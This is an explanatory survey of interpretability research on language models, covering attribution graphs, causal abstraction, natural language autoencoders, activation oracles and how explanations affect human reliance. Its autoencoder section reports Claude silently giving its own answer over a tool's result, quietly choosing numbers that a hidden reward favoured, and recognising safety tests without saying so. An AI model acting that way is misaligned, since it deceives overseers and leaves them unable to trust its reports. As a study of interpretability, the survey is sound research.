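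Chess provides better evidence of machine concepts that were new to people. Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for such concepts in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, and in 2023 reported teaching them to four top grandmasters. The players studied AlphaZero's moves in positions that illustrated a concept, then did better on new positions of the same kind. There were only four players, and practice may account for some of the improvement. They learned from examples without needing names for the concepts, though names might have helped them discuss what they had learned.

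### Will the difference disappear?

Some people expect human and machine concepts to converge as models improve. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a related idea, the Platonic representation hypothesis, that different models approach a shared representation of the world because they all learn from the same reality. They found that the better a language model predicted text, the more closely the similarities among its representations matched those in image models, though the match was far from complete.

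Evidence from chess also supports part of this view. Researchers had already found counterparts of human ideas such as king safety in chess programs, including AlphaZero, which learned without studying human games. There is even more reason to expect language models to share people's concepts, since they learn from human writing.

Hewitt and colleagues doubt that the gap will close. One meaningless word in a prompt can drastically change a model's response, which suggests that models respond to distinctions people do not notice. They also expect the gap to widen as machines surpass people, because people cannot yet have concepts for things they do not know how to do. AlphaZero's new concepts fit this prediction, but the grandmasters' progress suggests that people can close some of the gap by learning.

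Much of the disagreement comes from treating different kinds of convergence as one. Models could come to resemble one another without resembling people. They could also match people on which things are similar but differ on where the boundaries fall, as Gemma's letter features did.

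## Circuits and attribution graphs

A list of active features describes a model's state at one point, but not how the model gets from a prompt to an answer. To explain that process, researchers look for circuits, small sets of connected components that carry out a behaviour. Some look among the model's own components. Others build a replacement model, in which learned features replace the MLPs, and draw an attribution graph of how those features influenced one another on one prompt. A circuit drawn on the model itself may include the wrong components, but they do exist in the model. The features in an attribution graph were learned by a second network, so researchers also have to show that they correspond to something in the original model.

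### Circuits in the model itself

Researchers who work on the model itself usually treat its MLPs and attention heads (the units that work in parallel within an attention layer) as nodes, and they draw a connection wherever the output of one node feeds into a later one. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 connections, and researchers try to find the few that matter for a behaviour such as completing a sentence with the right name.

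Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, describe the usual procedure. The researcher runs the model $M$ on a prompt $q$ and on a corrupted version that lacks the essential clue. The score of a connection is the change in performance when its normal signal $e$ gives way to the signal $e'$ from the corrupted prompt:

$$a_e = L\big(M(q \mid e \leftarrow e')\big) - L\big(M(q)\big)$$

Here $L$ measures performance, for example how strongly the model's output favors the right name over the wrong one. If that measure falls from 4 to 1, the score is −3. Testing every connection separately is slow, so many programs estimate the scores with integrated gradients, then keep up to a set number of the most influential connections. Scoring connections one at a time can miss a backup pathway. In the earlier model with two pathways, each would score zero because the other still produces the output.

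The researcher chooses the prompts, the clue to remove and the size of the circuit, but the connections come from the model. However, a head or an MLP takes part in many unrelated computations, so a circuit can show where a model handles names without showing what information passes along the connections.

### Replacing the MLPs with features

Transcoders are an attempt to fix this. Whereas a sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation from itself, a transcoder reads what goes into an MLP and predicts what comes out, using a few active features. *Circuit Tracing* uses a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

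$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

The encoder turns the residual stream $x^{\ell}$ at layer $\ell$ into a list of feature activities $a^{\ell}$. The decoders add up the contributions of all features from layers 1 to $\ell$ to get $\hat{y}^{\ell}$, an approximation of the MLP's output. Training minimises the squared error of this approximation plus a penalty on active features, as with a sparse autoencoder.

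Anthropic's researchers trained cross-layer transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives the replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The researchers made this test fairly hard by using only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Even so, errors in early layers affect later ones, and a replacement that disagrees with the original this often cannot explain every answer the original gives.

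### From the replacement model to a diagram

The researchers therefore correct the copy separately for each prompt. They add back the transcoder's error at each layer and position, and freeze the attention weights and the factors that rescale activations at their values in the original. The corrected copy, called the local replacement model, reproduces the original's activations and output exactly. Because the corrections guarantee this match, it doesn't show whether the two models would respond alike to a change.

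Freezing these parts makes the direct influence of one feature on another a simple product:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

The source feature's activity is $a_s$, and the strength of its connection to the target on this prompt is $w_{s \to t}$. A source feature with activity 2 and a connection of strength 1.5 contributes 3 to the target. If another feature contributes 1 and an error term contributes 0.5, the target receives 4.5, which its threshold then turns into an activity. Error terms appear in the graph as nodes with outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, because nobody knows what produced them.

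Even a short prompt can give a graph with millions of arrows. A pruning program ranks the nodes by their total influence on the output through all paths, and by default keeps those responsible for about 80% of that influence. The researchers chose their thresholds by hand and call them arbitrary. For one prompt about an acronym, a threshold of 95% left 236 nodes, 80% left 55, and 70% left 27. The completeness score, which measures how much of the input to important nodes the remaining graph accounts for, fell from 0.87 at the 95% threshold to 0.58 at the 70% threshold.

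People then label the remaining features and group some of them into supernodes. In a prompt that the model completes with the acronym "DAG", three features respond to the word "digital" in different forms and contexts. Only the word's initial D matters for the acronym, so the researchers treat the three features as one unit. On a prompt about electronics, keeping them apart might make more sense. The researchers tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. They did not measure the quality of their groupings and left readers to judge whether they were sensible.

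| Step | How the result is reached | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Train the transcoder | Fitting to the MLPs' outputs | The number of features and the penalty on activity |
| Add the error terms | Exact calculation | Whether an explanation with unexplained parts is acceptable |
| Freeze attention | Copying from the original model | To leave the attention weights unexplained |
| Calculate the arrows | Exact calculation | Which output token to explain |
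| Prune the graph | Calculation of influence | The thresholds |
| Label the features | Human judgement | The names |
| Form supernodes | Human judgement | Which differences between features to ignore |

Pafla and colleagues' objection to imported categories applies most directly to the last two rows. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) replaces some of this judgement with rules. The software measures each feature on a set of test prompts, uses thresholds to classify its role, and groups features whose labels match. Others can repeat the grouping exactly, which is an improvement, but someone still had to choose the test prompts and thresholds.

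### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used these graphs to study how Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model could work out the state and then its capital, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

After grouping, the graph contained supernodes for Dallas, Texas, the word "capital", saying a capital, and saying "Austin". One path ran from Dallas to Texas and on to "Austin". Another ran from "capital" to saying a capital, which also promoted "Austin". Direct arrows also ran from Dallas to "Austin", so the graph contained both the two-step route and a shortcut. The labels leave out some detail. For example, one of the Texas features responds to text about the state's law and government, which has little to do with this question.

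The graph describes the local replacement model, so the researchers tested the graph against the original model, using labels and groups they had already fixed. They first suppressed one group at a time by setting its features to a negative multiple of their usual activity. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for saying a capital, and the model named other state capitals. When the researchers suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model gave answers that were not capitals.

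The researchers found the California features for the swap described earlier by running the same analysis on a prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. When they activated these features on the Dallas prompt and suppressed the Texas features, the original model answered "Sacramento". They also tried other places, and sometimes had to activate the features more strongly for places that were not US states.

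### What the swap establishes

Haiku itself produced the answer, so the result does not depend on whether the replacement model is accurate. If Haiku had only a memorised link from Dallas to Austin, swapping the represented state should not have produced the new state's capital. The swap is therefore good evidence that Haiku can use an intermediate representation of the state to find a capital.

The intervention is weaker evidence about how much the model relied on that route without intervention. The shortcut from Dallas was also present, and a strong enough intervention can overwhelm it. *Circuit Tracing* reports that setting a feature to zero often changes too little, so researchers use negative values, and that they often activate added features well above their typical levels. They suspect this is because their features capture only part of each mechanism. An unusually strong intervention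 might also work through routes that the model does not normally use.

The swap also does not show which features belong in the Texas group. The researchers changed activations along directions that one transcoder had learned. Another transcoder, with a different size or seed, might split the same change among different features, and a direction found from labelled sentences about Texas might also have worked. The result supports the claim that the model represents something like the state of Texas, but not the claim that this set of features is a unit in the model.

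Some of the other effects were almost bound to appear. The researchers froze attention and held the MLP outputs fixed throughout the layers they altered. A direct arrow from one feature to another then describes a fixed calculation, so suppressing the first nearly always has the predicted effect on the second. The informative effects are those further along, and Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to the effect on the model's output. *Circuit Tracing* also typically tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect, which makes the size of an effect hard to interpret. A null intervention of the kind Eftekharizadeh used for self-reports, matched for strength, would help show how much of the effect depends on the chosen features.

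Broader tests suggest that short steps in a graph are more reliable than long chains. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching off the first feature in the original model. When the researchers made the same small changes to the original model and the local replacement model, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew substantially over later layers.

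### Which prompts give readable graphs

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Pafla and colleagues cite about 35% for the same work, but the original figure is the better one to use. The original figure is an informal judgement by the people who built the method. They also note that their published examples are successes, and that even these capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

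Some of the failures occur because the graphs hold attention patterns fixed and don't explain how the model computes them. For example, Haiku correctly picks option B, 1945, in a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces "B" to a feature that is active just after the correct option, but it doesn't show what made the model treat that option as correct, because that depends on attention.

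Error terms can hide just as much. When a user wrote a request for malware in scrambled capitals, Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal began. This is discouraging for using the graphs to study attacks, because attackers often write unusual prompts, and a transcoder is likely to do badly on them.

Narrow features cause a different problem. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. A person who draws a box labelled "say 'during'" on one of these graphs is combining features that are separate in the transcoder, and the features in the box may change from prompt to prompt.

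Design choices that make a graph easier to read can also remove real steps. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately on each layer gave a chain of seven Copenhagen features. A cross-layer transcoder moved them all into the first layer and hid a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthened one another across layers. If the original model contains such a loop, the simpler graph misrepresents the model.

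Outsiders can now look for such failures. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library that produces attribution graphs for several popular models with public weights.

### Matching an algorithm to a network

A researcher can also start with an algorithm and look for it in the network, instead of tracing a graph and then interpreting it. For the Dallas prompt, the algorithm would find the state from the city, then the capital from the state. The theory of causal abstraction gives a test of whether the network carries out the algorithm. The test requires an alignment map, which specifies the activations that correspond to each variable in the algorithm. The network passes if changing a variable in the algorithm always leads to the same output as making the matching change in the network.

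*Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines interchange intervention accuracy as the share of swaps on which the algorithm and the network agree. Suppose a researcher takes prompts about 100 pairs of cities and, in each pair, replaces the state computed for the first prompt with the state computed for the second. The algorithm always gives the second state's capital. If the network does so for 90 pairs, the accuracy is 90%. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls the algorithm an exact abstraction of the network if the accuracy is 100%, and an approximate one if it is lower. The swap from Texas to California resembles one swap in such a test.

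But more than one algorithm can get a perfect score on the same network. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms on a tiny XOR network and found perfect matches for both. When they increased the width of such networks from two neurons per layer to five, the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700, and the number of ways to read circuits as logical steps rose from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one circuit reading.

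Language models are far larger, which could increase the number of valid explanations, but they also have to perform far more tasks, which could reduce it. Training a small network on up to four logic functions at once reduced the number of explanations, presumably because the network had less spare capacity for each function. But Méloux and colleagues still found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network trained on real-world data to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They suggest stricter rules, such as requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states and leave out only parts shown to have no effect.

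The alignment map can also perform the algorithm's computation itself, even when the network does not. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, a sufficiently complex map can align any algorithm with any network perfectly. Even a random network turns different inputs into different activations, so a flexible map can compute from an activation what the algorithm would do, then select another activation that happens to produce the desired output. In experiments, flexible maps reached over 80% accuracy on networks with random weights. They were nearly perfect at aligning random versions of Pythia with an algorithm for completing a sentence with the right name, a task those models had never learned.

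Restricting the map to linear functions avoids this, but a linear map may miss information that a network uses but stores in a more complicated way. There is no precise rule for how flexible the map should be, but the same experiments suggest a useful comparison. As Pythia's training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect score. A researcher could report the simplest map that works for the trained model and the simplest one that works for a random copy. Unlike a high score alone, a large difference in complexity between the two maps would be evidence that the model had learned something.

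### A score that can prefer the worse circuit

To choose among candidate circuits, researchers usually score each one by keeping its connections, replacing the signals on all the others, and measuring how closely the output matches the intact model's. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether this score identifies the better of two circuits of equal size.

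Their score is based on the KL divergence between the intact model's probabilities and the circuit's. They used separate prompts to decide which circuit was actually better. In all but one task, they counted how often the circuit gave the same answer as the intact model, even when that answer was wrong. They call a case misranking when the circuit with the better score does worse on these prompts.

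The researchers first made candidates without any search, by swapping parts of published circuits for the same number of other parts. In four tasks on pretrained language models, such as naming the right person or completing an acronym, the score misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs of candidates when the replacement signals came from other prompts (resampling). Replacing the signals with zeros could be much worse. In one task, the model has to complete a range of years with a later year, and the researchers counted how often each circuit's year was later. With zeros, the score misranked 53.4% of pairs, and in those pairs the circuit with the better score gave a later year 25.5 percentage points less often on average.

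Geng and colleagues then used circuits found by four automated search methods. With resampling, the score misranked between 13.2% and 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. This is better than chance, but a search that relies on the score can discard good circuits, and a more thorough search will not help if the score ranks worse circuits above better ones.

The researchers attribute misranking to context distortion. When the signals outside a circuit change, the parts inside it receive unfamiliar inputs and compute something different from usual. A circuit may score well because it works on these inputs, rather than because it resembles what the intact model does. To test this, the researchers restored some of the intact model's signals in 100 persistent misrankings. The ranking switched to favor the better circuit in 96 of them. The researchers had selected these cases, so the figure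 does not show how often context distortion causes misranking.

Some disagreement would be likely even without it. A small shift in probabilities can change the top answer when two answers are close, while a larger shift elsewhere may leave it unchanged. Measuring behaviour also involves replacing signals, so a "better" candidate is one that does better when cut off from the rest of the model. It would be sensible to compare candidates under several kinds of replacement, and to check them by changing their parts while the rest of the model runs normally.

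### Single prompts without a replacement model

Attribution graphs explain individual answers, whereas most circuits found in the original model cover a whole task. Wu and Barez try to combine the advantages of both by tracing a circuit for one prompt directly in the original model. This avoids the transcoder's errors and the need to train one.

The usual score breaks down in this setting. It divides the circuit's improvement over the corrupted prompt by the model's improvement, which can be very small. On one marketing question, the model's performance was −0.16 with the corrupted prompt and −0.04 with the real one, while the circuit's was 0.10. The circuit therefore appeared to recover more than 200% of the model's performance. Wu and Barez instead measure how far the circuit $C$ is from the model in either direction:

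$$\text{NDF} = 1 - \min\left(\left|\frac{L(M(q)) - L(C(q))}{L(M(q)) - L(M(q'))}\right|,\ 1\right)$$

Here $q'$ is the corrupted prompt. The circuit is 0.14 away from the model, more than the 0.12 gap between the two prompts, so it scores 0.

Standard search methods also did badly on single prompts. On astronomy questions, a leading method needed about a quarter of the connections in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to do better than a random selection. Wu and Barez noticed that a search on a paraphrase could find a good circuit when a search on the original question failed, which fits the finding that rewording a sentence changes which features are most active. They therefore generated many candidate circuits and kept the one with the best score. On general-knowledge exam questions, circuits with 1.3% of the model's connections recovered about 60% of its performance on average.

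In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, 1.3% is about 5,000 connections, which is far too many to read. The connections also run between whole attention heads and MLPs, so researchers still have to interpret the signals they carry. Wu and Barez suggest that researchers can use sparse autoencoders for this. Errors in the autoencoder would then no longer affect which connections are in the circuit, but the features and their names would still depend on the choices of the people who trained the autoencoder and labelled them.

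## English descriptions of internal states

A researcher who draws a circuit has to name its parts. A natural language autoencoder instead turns an activation directly into a few sentences of English, but developers still influence the wording, because part of the vocabulary comes from the text they use to start the training.

### The round trip from activation to text

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built these autoencoders for several Claude models. They kept the target model's weights fixed and trained two copies of it. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives a standard prompt to describe an activation. The activation replaces the embedding of a placeholder token in the prompt. The verbaliser then continues the prompt as any language model would, writing four or five short passages.

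The second copy, the reconstructor, has only the layers up to the one that the activation came from. It reads the description but has no access to the activation. A learned linear map, plus a constant, turns its state at the last token into a guess at the original activation. Training minimises the average squared error of this guess:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{AV}(\cdot \mid h)}\big[\lVert h - \text{AR}(z)\rVert^2\big]$$

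Here $h$ is the activation, scaled to length 1, $z$ is a description of it that the verbaliser (AV) might write, and $\text{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructor's estimate of $h$ from that description. The reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression. The verbaliser needs reinforcement learning because it affects the error only through its choice of words, and no gradient passes through that choice. For the open models, the program samples several descriptions of one activation and makes those that led to better estimates more likely.

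The usual score is the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

The denominator is the error from always guessing the average activation, $\bar{h}$. If that error is 0.5 and the autoencoder's is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The autoencoders for Claude reached an FVE of about 0.6 to 0.8, so their descriptions failed to convey about 20% to 40% of the variation.

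### What keeps the text readable

The loss would be just as low if the verbaliser wrote gibberish that the reconstructor could decode. In some early runs, the text did become garbled while the FVE rose.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevent this by first training both copies on summaries. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the summaries by reading snippets of text and listing what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbaliser learned to write the summary from the activation at the snippet's last token, and the reconstructor learned to produce that activation from the summary. This alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. During the main training, a KL divergence penalty grows as the verbaliser's wording moves away from what it learned from the summaries.

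The descriptions are therefore in the style Claude uses when someone asks it to imagine another model's thoughts. The request also suggested what to look for, including signals of genre and narrative momentum. If a description mentions genre, the category may have come from the request. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases, which they did not study carefully.

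*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested the effect of the summaries by altering them and training autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. In one version, every summary ended with a call for the destruction of Carthage. The main training removed this sentence within the first 100 of its 780 steps, presumably because it used up space without helping the reconstructor.

False summaries had a more lasting effect. When Claude tried to make every statement about the text false, the finished autoencoder reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the normal version. But a judge found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% normally. The FVE probably stayed high partly because the false summaries usually still quoted the snippet's last word correctly. An autoencoder trained only on the paragraph about that word reached an FVE of 0.67.

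Even in the normal version, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during the main training. The autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 did better, though a different model judged it. Its claims were plausible 64% of the time for themes, 28% for named things and 24% for details, yet its FVE was only 0.61. A higher FVE is therefore a poor reason to believe one autoencoder's claims over another's.

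Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested individual claims by replacing each with a false alternative and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. In a released autoencoder for Qwen, only about 2% of specific claims made a detectable difference. This is a lower bound, because the test often missed information known to be in the activation. In toy models, Dingeto also found private codes, in which the reconstructor relied on false wording that was of no use to a separately trained one.

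Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly. This is good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording. It is weaker evidence against a code in which one false statement regularly stands for something else, because a faithful translation would preserve the false statement.

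### Four investigations of Claude

Because individual claims are so unreliable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues look for themes that recur over several tokens and then check them by other means. In their simplest case, Opus 4.6 completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". Descriptions of its state before it wrote that line already mentioned a rabbit. Lindsey and colleagues had found similar planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

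To test this, the researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor, took the difference $\Delta$ between the results, and added it to the model's real activation at the line break:

$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. At high enough strengths, "rabbit" disappeared and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house", but the edit succeeded only about half the time. When the researchers replaced the whole activation with the edited reconstruction, the rhyme did not change, perhaps because the plan mattered more at another layer or was spread over several tokens.

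The second investigation began because an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the descriptions referred to Russian long before the model wrote any, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". Across five conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions consistently mentioned the language that the model later used and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response.

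In the third case, the model had to use a tool to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and used that instead of the tool's result. An attribution graph supported this account. Features for "ends with 91" were active on the original problem and influenced the final answer more than the tool's result did. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers did not conclude that it had planned to deceive.

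The fourth investigation examined whether Claude recognises safety tests without saying so. The researchers took descriptions at 50 random tokens in each response and counted the response as showing awareness if any description referred to an evaluation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the public announcement of the method, gives rates of 16% on a test of destructive coding, where Claude never mentioned being tested, and 26% on a standard programming benchmark, compared with under 1% in ordinary use.

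Nobody can observe the model's belief directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the rates moved as expected. They compared tests with real use, rewrote prompts to make them more realistic, and added or subtracted a direction associated with being tested. The rates generally moved the right way, though several differences for the rewritten prompts were too small to distinguish from noise. On a blackmail test, the method detected awareness less often than Claude openly stated it, probably because it sampled only 50 tokens of a long response. The researchers therefore recommend using the rates only for comparisons.

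### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a successful round trip shows only that a description contains enough information to recover the activation. Suppose a description lists words on which a state is active, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. Those words alone may be enough for the reconstructor to recover the activation. If so, deleting the claim about softening bad news would not lower the reconstruction score. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only to the extent that the new wording changed the reconstruction.

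In an experiment by the developers, removing true claims from descriptions harmed the reconstruction more than removing false ones, but removing false claims related to the text harmed it more than removing unrelated false ones. Šekrst and Geld point out that this result is expected if the score rewards closeness instead of truth. However, all of these claims were about the text the model was reading, so the experiment did not test claims about what a state does.

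The edited descriptions are the most obvious counterexample, since changing a word in them changed the model's behaviour. Šekrst and Geld reply that the new word only directs the reconstructor to another region of activation space. The evidence that this region affects behaviour comes from the model's output, not from the reconstruction score.

They are right about the score, but the edits still test more than identification. In another experiment, the user asked for an odd number while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus usually chose an even number and did not mention the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting difference to the model's activation. Opus chose odd numbers more often than after a random change. The edit in the couplet might just have promoted the word "mouse", but this one changed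 only the words about reward, and the model's choice shifted in the direction expected from the new meaning.

The developers conclude that the description captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld think the added signal may have worked like a new instruction that even numbers were penalised. On either view, the model can use such information, but adding it does not show that the original state already played the same role. The effect also depended on the size of the reward, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

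Šekrst and Geld make a similar objection to the results on evaluation awareness. A state that responded to artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would also differ between tests and real use, and would weaken as the prompts became more realistic. This is a good objection to two of the three checks but is less convincing against the third, the added direction, which the researchers derived by comparing a prompt that mentioned testing with a matched one that did not. However, that check mainly shows that the verbaliser can report such a signal when someone adds it.

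*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations on a larger scale. The researchers collected unexpected behaviours from two models, edited the prompts, and measured how often each behaviour recurred. Claude Opus 4.8 then predicted whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Its predictions were no better when it could consult a natural language autoencoder than when it read only the conversation. The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never stated that one caused the other. Most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes, and more sophisticated ones may be easier to read from activations.

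More training does not necessarily improve the descriptions. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that scores for detecting whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer stopped improving after 100 of 500 steps. Scores for identifying a plausible method behind a maths answer then fell, even as reconstruction improved. They also rewarded true claims in a short final stage of training, which made descriptions of the text more accurate. But the judge ignored claims about the model's inner state because it could not check them.

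Šekrst and Geld propose reporting the identifying and characterising parts of a description separately, and marking untested characterisations as hypotheses. To test a characterisation, a researcher could edit it and check whether the reconstruction changes. If it does, the researcher can add the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation and compare the effect with what the characterisation predicts. This would partly address their concern that there are no independent checks for hidden aims, where nobody knows the right answer. The researcher would still need a matched null edit to show that the effect depended on the characterisation.

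### Asking questions about an activation

A researcher can train a model to answer questions about activations instead of waiting for a description to mention a topic. The training data come from conversations in which an instruction determines the answer. For example, if a user has told the assistant to discuss quantum mechanics, the model learns to report that topic from the assistant's activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained such models on a wider range of questions and on activations from different layers.

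The categories in a question can influence an oracle's answer. An oracle asked whether Claude thinks a user is Russian can guess yes because the question suggests it. A natural language autoencoder that mentions the subject unprompted gives better evidence, though its vocabulary still comes partly from the summaries. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned their verbalisers into oracles, simple changes in the wording of a question shifted scores by up to ten percentage points.

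Oracles also produce made-up answers. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* found that one oracle gave fabricated numbers when asked about arithmetic and was close to chance at predicting whether a model was about to answer A or B. However, it predicted neighbouring tokens in a chain of thought better than a language model given the same text, scoring 0.38 against 0.30 for the next token and 0.45 against 0.20 for the previous one. Its answers therefore seem to contain some information from the activations.

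A correct answer may reveal nothing about how the target model works. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that text. *Do Natural Language Interpretability Methods Convey Privileged Information?* found that methods for describing activations could succeed on existing benchmarks without access to the target model's internals.

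Secrets that a model does not write down make a better test. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used models that other researchers had trained to keep a word secret. They subtracted the original model's activations from those of the trained version and had an autoencoder describe the difference. The descriptions revealed the word for most of the models.

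Bazzani and Mossing tested knowledge that nobody had planted. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, an essay writer's native language and the period of a book. For almost every wording of the questions, it answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the original text. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so the text contained clues that a more capable model could use. The verbaliser, which wrote the descriptions, was also first trained on summaries by another Claude model, and may have learned from them to make some of these inferences itself.

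## What explanations do for people who rely on the answers

An explanation can match a model closely and still do little to help someone decide whether to accept the model's answer. Researchers usually study this by giving people a task, an AI's answer and an explanation, then counting how often participants accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Pafla and colleagues start instead from what an explanation lets people do, and illustrate this approach with a hypothetical clinic.

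### A score and a chat assistant

The clinic has to decide which patients with chest pain should see a heart specialist the same day. Staff record four facts, each as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is not, and calculate a score:

$$s = 1.0\,(\text{abnormal ECG}) + 1.0\,(\text{raised troponin}) + 0.5\,(\text{age over 65}) - 1.0\,(\text{clear non-cardiac cause})$$

An ECG records the heart's electrical activity, and troponin is a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. The clinic fast-tracks anyone who scores at least 2. One patient is over 65 and has an abnormal ECG, but the troponin result has not arrived, so it counts as 0. The patient's score is 1.0 + 0.5 = 1.5, which is too low to be fast-tracked. When the result comes back raised, the nurse changes that one entry and the score rises to 2.5.

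Staff can use the same rule to work out how the score would change if the patient's details were different. If the patient were younger, the score would be 2.0, which is still enough. With a normal ECG, it would be 1.5, which is too low. The nurse can therefore give the reason as "abnormal ECG and raised troponin", leaving out age, and a doctor can check this by arithmetic.

The clinic later adds a chat assistant based on a language model. It recommends fast-tracking the patient and gives plausible reasons. The doctor asks what would happen if only the troponin result changed from raised to normal. The assistant replies that this depends on the overall picture and that it would still lean towards fast-tracking. Its recommendation and reasons shift when the nurse enters a new result, but staff cannot tell whether they shifted by the right amount, because the reasons do not specify what effect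 a new result should have.

Pafla and colleagues use the term "affordance" for something a system lets a person do, such as change one fact and see a dependable effect. Drawing on the enactivist view of explanation as a shared activity, they propose that an explanation should let people probe a system, predict what it will do, contest its decisions and repair what goes wrong. The score meets this criterion because staff can change an entry, calculate the result, dispute a weight and correct a mistake. Rationales and saliency maps usually fail because people cannot determine from either what will happen after a change. Pafla and colleagues allow that a language model could meet the criterion if it came with something people could edit, such as a record of its intermediate results, and they do not conclude that simple models are always better.

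A system can be predictable and still make bad decisions. If the clinic's score gave too little weight to troponin, staff could predict every result correctly and still send the wrong patients home. Staff also need to know when a recommendation is wrong, and most experiments have tested whether people can tell.

### Accepting right and wrong answers alike

Early experiments seemed to show that explanations made people more accurate. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that the AI in these experiments was usually much better at the task than the people. In one experiment, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help. The AI alone was right 87% of the time, so participants would have done better still by accepting all of its answers.

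Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer questions from a law school admission test. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and others also saw highlighted words or a short written argument. On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw the highlighted words 88%.

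In all three tasks, explanations did not help people significantly more than showing them the AI's confidence, even when a person had written the explanations. They tended to help when the AI was right and do harm when it was wrong. The exception was book reviews, where highlighting helped people catch the AI's mistakes, perhaps because most people found those reviews easy to judge.

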